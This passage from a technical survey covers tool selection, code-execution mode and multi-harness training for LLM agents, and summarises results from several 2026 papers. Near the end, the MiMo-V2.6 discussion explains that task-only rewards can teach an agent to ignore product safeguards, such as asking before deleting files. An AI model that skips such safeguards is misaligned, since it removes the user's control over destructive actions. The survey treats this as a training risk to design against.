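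The paper also links this collapse to agents choosing the wrong tools. That doesn't follow from the formula, which describes how the list was made and doesn't measure how well a model reads it. Sonnet 4 completed all of Babu and Iyer's tasks with all 100 tools in view, even though BoR is zero by definition when every tool is shown. Under this metric, one relevant tool is enough, although a task may need all four. The metric also has no term for the consequences of a miss, which can end the task, while one unneeded definition may add only a few hundred tokens.

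A follow-up paper, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026), used the metric to train a small program that sets how many tools to list for each request. The program goes down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time and decides when to stop. It earns a reward if the list contains the right tool, and a larger reward if that list is also short.

They tested the lists with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, with an inventory of 370 functions and a keyword-based retriever. Claude had to pick exactly one tool:

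| | Adaptive list | Always five tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 2.2 | 5 |
| Right tool in the list | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| Claude picks it, if it is in the list | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Claude picks it, all requests | 71.7% | 73.3% |

A user would care more about the fourth row than the third, which the paper emphasises. In the fourth row, the fixed list did better by only two requests out of 120, so it is fair to call this a tie. The adaptive list used fewer tokens.

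The 93.1% and 87.1% also cover different requests, because the adaptive list left out the right tool more often when the request was hard. On the 23 requests where the retriever ranked the right tool second to fifth, the adaptive list included that tool only 62.3% of the time. When it did, Claude picked correctly 76.8% of the time. Over all 23 requests, Claude therefore chose correctly about 48% of the time with the adaptive list, compared with 60.9% with the list of five.

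The 78 requests where the retriever ranked the right tool first are better evidence that extra tools distract the model, because every list for those requests included the right tool. Claude picked it 94.9% of the time from five tools and 96.2% of the time from the adaptive list. The four wrong tools in the five-tool list therefore distracted Claude into missing the right one on about four of the 78 requests.

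Improving the retriever mattered more than adjusting the length of the list. When the team replaced keyword matching with embeddings, a list of five tools included the right one for 97.5% of requests, up from 84.2%. No rule for choosing the length can make up for a ranking that carries little information. On another benchmark, MetaTool, the keyword retriever was so weak that the program learned to show about 81 of 100 tools.

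### Calling tools from a script

In code execution mode, the agent sees very few definitions and most tool results never reach it. The steps are usually these:

1. The agent looks up the tools it needs and receives stubs, which are short function signatures in a language such as Python.
2. It writes a script that calls those functions, with loops and conditions where necessary.
3. A sandbox runs the script and passes the calls on to the MCP servers.
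4. Only what the script prints goes into the context.

Suppose the agent has to check whether other tickets report the same error as ticket 412. With ordinary tool calls, it might fetch 60 tickets and read each one in full. It could instead use a script to fetch them in a loop, search their text, and print only the three that match.

Researchers have compared this method with ordinary tool calls in three different settings. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, used 34 tasks on ten real servers from MCP-Bench, with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Rai built 12 simulated servers with 42 tools and tested three open models on 119 tasks. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, connected no outside services. They removed the usual tools from Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.5),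 leaving only `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands.

### When scripts save money

Scripts save the most tokens when a task chains many calls or returns a lot of data. Felendler and colleagues found that code execution used fewer tokens, fewer turns and less time with all three models, and that the token savings grew when a task involved two or three servers. They chart the savings but don't state totals. A few tasks took unusually long, mostly because the agent spent time looking for tools. In Rai's tests, code execution cut token use by 70% to 90%.

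The savings were smaller and less regular when Yang and colleagues applied the method to coding agents. They ran 93 computation tasks and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench three times each, and compared `execute_code` with the cheaper of two alternatives, the agent's default tools or a shell without editing tools:

| Task and agent | Change in cost | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | −24.6% | None |
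| Computation, Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Bug fixing, Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
| Bug fixing, Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant.

Codex saved money on bug fixes because it used scripts to combine operations and trim long results. It made 17.1 tool calls per attempt instead of 22.9, and its longest results were less than half as long. Claude made slightly more calls than before. It also had to write each edit as a script instead of using its usual editing tool, and its output grew by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from bugs that it failed to fix or fixed only some of the time. On the 49 bugs that it usually fixed with any set of tools, the cost differed by 4.1%.

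Giving Codex fewer tools did not by itself save money. When Yang and colleagues removed its editing tools but kept the shell and ordinary calls, the cost of bug fixing rose by 4.8%. The cost fell only when Codex could put several operations into one script.

### When scripts raise success

Only Rai's experiment found a clear improvement in success, and it depended on a detail of the stubs. A stub can state what a function returns, such as a list of tickets that each have an `id` and a `title`, or it can state only that the function returns a dictionary or a list. Rai tested both kinds:

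| Model | Ordinary MCP calls | Scripts, return types not declared | Scripts, return types declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Declaring the return types raised Nemotron's success by 39.5 points and Gemma's by 22.7, but made no significant difference to Qwen's. A plausible reason for the large effects is that an agent writing a script has to write the code that uses a result before the result exists, so it must guess the result's structure if the stub doesn't give it. An agent making ordinary calls sees each result before choosing its next step. Rai allowed up to three scripts per task, which left some room to print a result and try again, and Qwen may have been better at doing this.

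When the stubs didn't declare types, scripts were cheaper than ordinary calls for Gemma and Nemotron but solved fewer tasks. A company that tested code execution with such stubs might conclude that its model can't write good scripts, when the problem was the missing type information.

These results need caution because Rai wrote the type descriptions by hand and refined them on similar tasks. The 119 tasks also come from only 21 templates, and the simulated tools never fail or take time to respond. MCP lets a server declare the structure of its results, but nobody has yet measured how much the declarations on real servers would help.

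Rai preregistered the prediction that putting a retriever in front of code execution would bring a further gain. Over 238 tasks, the retriever raised Gemma's success from 87.8% to 94.5% and Nemotron's from 52.9% to 67.6%, while Qwen's fell from 99.6% to 98.3%. On a combined score for success, tokens and time, none of the three differences was statistically significant. Code execution already hides tools, and adding a retriever to hide more isn't clearly better, at least for a model that already writes good scripts.

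### When scripts do neither

Bug fixing with Claude Code is the clearest case where restricting the agent to scripts didn't help, since it neither saved money nor fixed more bugs. Ticket 412 is mostly bug fixing, so a programmer using Claude Code would do better to keep the editing tool and use scripts for the tracker and the database.

Scripts also suit some tasks badly because the agent has to plan too far ahead. In Felendler and colleagues' tests, scripts gave similar quality to single calls on most tasks but lower quality on some that involved three servers, where the agent left out a condition or made another planning error when writing the script. An agent making one call at a time could notice the problem and adjust. The tests included only four three-server tasks, so that finding is tentative. Tasks that required judgement about text, such as summarising Wikipedia or Reddit pages,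 also sometimes went better step by step.

### Is looking for tools a skill the model has practised?

All these methods hide tools from the agent, which could replace one unpractised skill (choosing from a long list) with another (searching for tools). An agent trained with a shell and an editor has always had every tool in view. It has never had to recognise that a hidden tool might help, describe that tool in a query, or decide whether to search again after poor results.

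Some of the failures fit this. Copilot's model opened several wrong groups before it found the merge tool, and Rai's agent kept requesting more tools without making progress. Coding agents tend to skip connected tools when the shell seems good enough. They will probably skip them more often if they have to search for them first, though no published experiment appears to have measured this.

Anthropic's figures are evidence on the other side. Opus 4 gained 25 points with tool search, even though it probably hadn't trained with the feature, since it came out in May 2025, six months before tool search did. Searching for a tool resembles searching a repository or the web, which models practise a great deal, so that experience may carry over. Code execution has a similar advantage for coding agents, because writing short scripts is close to what they do in training.

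Developers have said little in public about training agents to work with large tool inventories. GitHub says it next plans to explore how embeddings, memory and "reinforcement signals" could produce agents that learn how to use tools as well as which to pick, but it reports no results from this work. Its routing system instead reduces how much the model has to search for tools.

Repantis and colleagues and Rai also trained the component that chooses the list and left the agent unchanged. Rai's retriever had to judge whether each candidate tool was needed, and in the first two attempts it reached a perfect score within about 40 steps because the distractors were too easy. A rule that looked only at tool names would have been right 91% of the time. Rai removed many of the obvious cases and started again. An agent learning to search would also need plausible distractors, or it could earn its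 rewards without reading the descriptions.

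## Does training on more varied tools and harnesses close the gap?

Hiding tools from the agent leaves the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model on more tools, call formats or harnesses, so that a user's setup is more familiar to it.

Varied training usually helps in harnesses that resemble the ones used in training. Gains in a completely different harness are smaller and sometimes absent. None of the experiments so far isolates the effect of practising with a long list of tools.

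### MiniMax's attempt to add more tools

*Aligning to What?* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M2 model. The team first assumed a model would learn to handle unfamiliar tools if it trained on enough different ones. It began with a Python interpreter, a search engine and a browser, then increased the number and variety of tools. Benchmark scores rose to a respectable level, but performance fell sharply when the team moved the model to another harness.

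The MiniMax team decided that tools were only one of the things that change between setups. It built training data that also varied the system prompt, the user's request, the environment (such as files and codebases) and the tools' responses. MiniMax says M2 then did better than expected in obscure harnesses that the team had barely considered.

This account is plausible, but MiniMax publishes no figures for the number of tools, the size of the collapse or the scores after the change. The team also varied everything together, so even with those figures it would be hard to tell which kind of variety helped.

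In the Qwen Team's tests, the next version, M2.1, performed fairly consistently across coding harnesses but much less so across custom call formats. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* lists its average score across the formats as 77.3%, with a range of 48.0% to 93.8%.

MiniMax went much further with M2.5. According to MiniMax's *Forge* (2026), the training system supports hundreds of types of harness, including coding agents that rely heavily on MCP, and thousands of call formats. The company reports consistent improvements across them. These totals don't show how many tools the model had to choose from at once.

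### Practising more call formats

The Qwen Team trained models on different numbers of tool templates while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. A template determines how tool definitions, calls and results appear in the text, and the formats included JSON, XML, Python-style calls and TypeScript-style interfaces. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of templates increased.

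The total amount of data was fixed, so the gain can't come from extra practice at fixing bugs. The models may have learned to fix more bugs, or they may have failed fewer attempts because of malformed tool calls. Either change would help users, but it wouldn't involve choosing from a longer list of tools.

Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, show how much damage a single format can do. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate successful attempts by a larger Qwen model. In one set of tests, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, every harness offered the same functions, and only the prompt, the call syntax and the layout of results differed. Each score is the share of multi-turn tasks solved:

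| Format used in training | Tested with native calls | Tested with JSON | Tested with Python-style calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% |
| Native calls only | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% |
| JSON only | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| Python-style calls only | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% |

After training on native calls, the model lost almost all its ability to solve the tasks in JSON, although the functions were the same. Training on all three formats avoided this loss and gave the best score in every column. This mixed training also used more examples, but in a separate test on medical-record tasks, it kept much of its advantage when the researchers matched the number of examples.

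The benefit was less reliable in a harness left out of training. In all six test settings, the model trained in three harnesses beat the worst model trained in only one, by 10 to 66 points. But compared with the untrained model, it did better on medical records and tasks using everyday apps, about the same on function calling and worse on reasoning puzzles. Some of these settings used shell-based harnesses such as Terminus, so they changed more than the call format.

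Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model that fails in a new harness lacks knowledge of the task or of the interface. They wrote "rehearsal" exercises that state exactly what to do, such as listing a folder and creating a file named after its first entry, so the model only has to carry out the steps in the right format.

With native calls as the target format, the model scored 8.5% after training on real tasks in the other formats and 32.5% after rehearsal alone, both below the untrained model's 44.6%. Combining the two gave 58.8%, slightly more than the 55.2% from training on real tasks in the target format. The model had evidently learned something useful about the tasks from training in the other formats but couldn't apply it until it had practised native calls.

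Adaptation could then take less work, because a developer might write simple exercises for a new interface instead of collecting expert solutions in it. But Lee and colleagues produced the rehearsal examples with a model already trained on the target format, so a developer would need another model that can use the new interface reliably.

RL did much less damage than imitation. RL in Terminus alone raised the original model's score on the easier reasoning puzzles from 18.8% to 41.1% in that harness and didn't lower it in the three others. One likely reason is that RL reinforces calls the model already makes, while imitation trains it to copy another model's text closely.

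### 243 harnesses from five components

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied harnesses more systematically. They divided a harness into five components and prepared three versions of each:

| Component | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules in a simulated product setting | The same rules in a story with roles |
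| Tool interface | Original names, such as `execute_bash` | Related names, plus distractor tools | Meaningless names, plus distractor tools |
| Tool results | Raw output | Added details about simulated infrastructure | Added XML-style details, such as exit codes |
| Context | Full history | Summaries, with the last five turns kept in full | Summaries in a separate file, with the last three turns kept in full |
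| Workflow | No set procedure | Plan before acting | Plan, then check progress every three steps |

Five components with three versions each can be combined into 3⁵ = 243 harnesses. The team trained on 18 of them, chosen so that each version appears six times and each pair of versions from two different components appears exactly twice. Any two components have 3 × 3 = 9 possible pairs, so the number of harnesses in a balanced set must be a multiple of nine. The set also needs at least 11 harnesses, by a standard result in experimental design, so 18 is the smallest possible size.

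The team tested on another 18 combinations and on Claude Code, which was not in the set of 243. Claude Code is the harder test because all the individual versions in the 18 test harnesses had appeared in training, and only their combinations were new.

The training tasks were general office and file work rather than bug fixes in repositories. The main RL method was GRPO, which runs several rollouts of the same task and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

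| Benchmark and test harness | Untrained | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | 18.1% | 37.3% | 52.8% |
| ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | 33.9% | 39.0% | 45.4% |
| JobBench-Easy, new combinations | 7.2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| JobBench-Easy, Claude Code | 6.8% | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| PinchBench, new combinations | 32.7% | 45.6% | 56.2% |
| PinchBench, Claude Code | 32.7% | 41.0% | 51.5% |

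On ClawGym-Bench, training in 18 harnesses instead of one added 15.5 points in new combinations and 6.4 points in Claude Code. On JobBench-Easy in Claude Code, the model scored slightly lower after single-harness training than before it. A 30-billion-parameter model also scored lower on PinchBench in Claude Code after single-harness training, falling from 51.5% to 50.3%. Both declines are about one point and could be due to chance, but neither model showed a measurable gain on these tests, even though the same training helped them elsewhere.

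Training in more harnesses barely lowered performance in the original one. In that harness, the larger model solved 59.8% of ClawGym-Bench tasks after training in it alone and 59.6% after training in 18 harnesses.

### Why the choice of harness matters

The single harness in the table is the plainest of the 243, with the first version of every component. This makes it a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B separately in three other harnesses, and all three gave better results on average:

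| Training harness | New combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plainest | 31.1% | 28.6% |
| Alternative 1 | 35.8% | 36.1% |
| Alternative 2 | 33.5% | 33.1% |
| Alternative 3 | 35.2% | 32.7% |
| All 18 | 40.9% | 37.2% |

When tested in Claude Code, the model trained in the best single harness scored within about a point of the model trained in 18. That single harness used related tool names with distractors, summarized the history aggressively, and required a plan with regular checks. Practice with these complications may have prepared the model for a complex product, though a developer wouldn't have known beforehand which harness to pick. Training in 18 harnesses had a clearer advantage in new combinations.

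More harnesses weren't always better. On ClawGym-Bench, training on three well-chosen harnesses produced about three quarters of the total gain in new combinations. Training on eighteen harnesses chosen at random did slightly worse than that. With the same training budget, using all 243 harnesses did worse than using a selected set of 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

The number of tools varied in this project, but the results don't show its effect. Two versions of the tool interface added distractor tools, but Bai and colleagues don't state how many. Both versions also renamed the real tools, so a longer list always came with unfamiliar names. The test set contains six harnesses with each version of the interface, but the paper reports only the average over all 18. To isolate the effect of the longer list, the team would have needed another version that kept the original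 names and added the distractors.

According to a language model that judged the recorded attempts, the trained model improved most at keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors. It improved less at using renamed tools. Much of the benefit may therefore have little to do with tool choice.

### Training in several real harnesses

Bai and colleagues wrote most of their harnesses for the experiment. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, instead trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in existing agent products. The tasks were everyday jobs such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. The team compared training in ZeroClaw, a lightweight agent, with training in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, using SFT followed by RL in both cases:

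| Harnesses in training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

The jump in Codex from 16.8% to 32.5% is not evidence of better transfer, because the model in the last row had trained in every harness in this test, including Codex. Only the model trained solely in ZeroClaw was tested in unfamiliar harnesses, where it gained about a quarter to a third as much as it did in ZeroClaw. The scores in the last row also match those of the project's main model, which the paper elsewhere describes as having trained in ReAct as well.

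The same project provides a rare test of a trained agent on real MCP servers, using 89 MCPAtlas tasks and 20 servers. The untrained model solved 12.4% of the tasks, while the main model solved 23.6% after SFT and 28.1% after RL. Training on automatically generated tasks evidently helped with real servers, but the gain from RL is only four tasks. The project reports no score for a model trained in a single harness, so the benefit of variety is unknown.

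RL also made the agent use the shell less and dedicated tools more in ZeroClaw. Shell calls fell from 22.6% of all calls in 100 attempts before RL to 13.9% in 100 attempts after it. Both models had trained on the same mix of harnesses, so this shift came from RL rather than from greater variety. It is still encouraging for anyone who connects MCP servers, because fairly brief training (343 tasks) was enough to reduce the agent's preference for the shell.

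*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for coding agents. In a controlled comparison, RL on attempts from several harnesses gave modest gains over SFT in those harnesses, but no significant improvement over SFT in a harness left out of training. Scores differed much more between harnesses than between training methods. The comparison used only one held-out harness and one fixed set of attempts, and RL that collects new attempts as the model improves might transfer better.

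### When mixing harnesses costs something

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, tested whether practice in other harnesses improves a model in its original one. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on app tasks (AppWorld), bug fixing (SWE-Gym) and database tasks (DBBench), then tested it in the original harness. The table shows the share of tasks that it solved at least once in three attempts:

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
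|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness only | 60.3% | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| Original harness and Claude Code, in a fixed mix | 57.6% | 25.6% | 65.7% |
| Original harness, with extra attempts after failures | 61.8% | 25.6% | 67.3% |
| Original harness, with other harnesses after failures | 67.6% | 38.8% | 73.3% |

Mixing Claude Code into training slightly lowered two of the three scores. Using other harnesses only when the model failed in the original one worked much better. In that method, the model first makes a group of attempts in the original harness. If they all fail, GRPO can't learn from them because none did better than the rest. The system then selects several variants of the original harness, lets the model try once in each, and trains on those attempts instead.

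The third row is a control because, like the last row, it gives the model more attempts at tasks it failed. Most of the benefit in the last row must therefore come from the different harnesses or from how the system selects them. In bug fixing, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 24.4% to 38.8%, but the average success rate over three attempts rose less, from 22.5% to 28.8%.

On AppWorld, the model trained this way looked up an app's documentation before first using it in 67.6% of attempts, compared with 38.2% after ordinary RL. An agent with that habit might be less likely to ignore the programmer's documentation library. The trained model also did best in Claude Code and OpenClaw, two harnesses it wasn't trained in, but it scored lower there than in its original harness.

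### Should a model and its harness stay together?

A company that controls both the model and the product could avoid much of this problem by training the model in the harness its users will have. Two results support this approach well. In OpenForge RL, the model improved greatly in Codex only after training in Codex, and in CoTrace, a small set of attempts from the chosen harness was more useful than a larger mixed set. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* also recommends treating an agent's performance as dependent on both the model and the harness.

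Yu and colleagues built their training system for this purpose. They argue that open research teams often train in a simplified copy of a harness because standard RL software can't run the real one, so the training harness differs from the deployed one even before users change anything.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a reason not to run RL in a finished product's harness. Product harnesses contain safeguards, procedures and many instructions that the reward for completing a task doesn't measure, so a model can learn to ignore them. For example, if a product tells the agent to ask before deleting files but the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, the agent gains no reward by asking. The MiMo team instead trains on "mini-harnesses" built from simple modules, for coding and other work, which also makes it easier to control what varies.

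MiniMax takes the opposite approach and trains through complete agents, including ones whose internal workings are hidden from its training system. A reward that penalises ignored instructions could address part of the MiMo team's objection, but the developer would need a way to detect when instructions were ignored.

In a comparison by Bai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B averaged 33.4% in Claude Code after RL in OpenClaw and 37.2% after RL in the 18 simpler harnesses. That favours varied training for a model that will move to another product. It doesn't settle which training is better for a company that keeps its model in OpenClaw, because the paper doesn't report how the OpenClaw-trained model scored in OpenClaw.

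The developer of an open model can't control which harness people use it in, and even a company with its own product can't determine every tool in advance if the product supports MCP. Training in the product's harness would prepare the model for that harness's core tools, call format and context management, but not for tools the programmer connects, such as an issue tracker.

The company could combine the two approaches by keeping its own harness and varying the connected servers during training. Some rollouts would have no servers and others would have dozens, with different names, overlapping tools and descriptions of uneven quality. The reward would need to cover both tasks that require a connected tool and tasks where the shell is better, or the model could learn to prefer connected tools or the shell regardless of the task.
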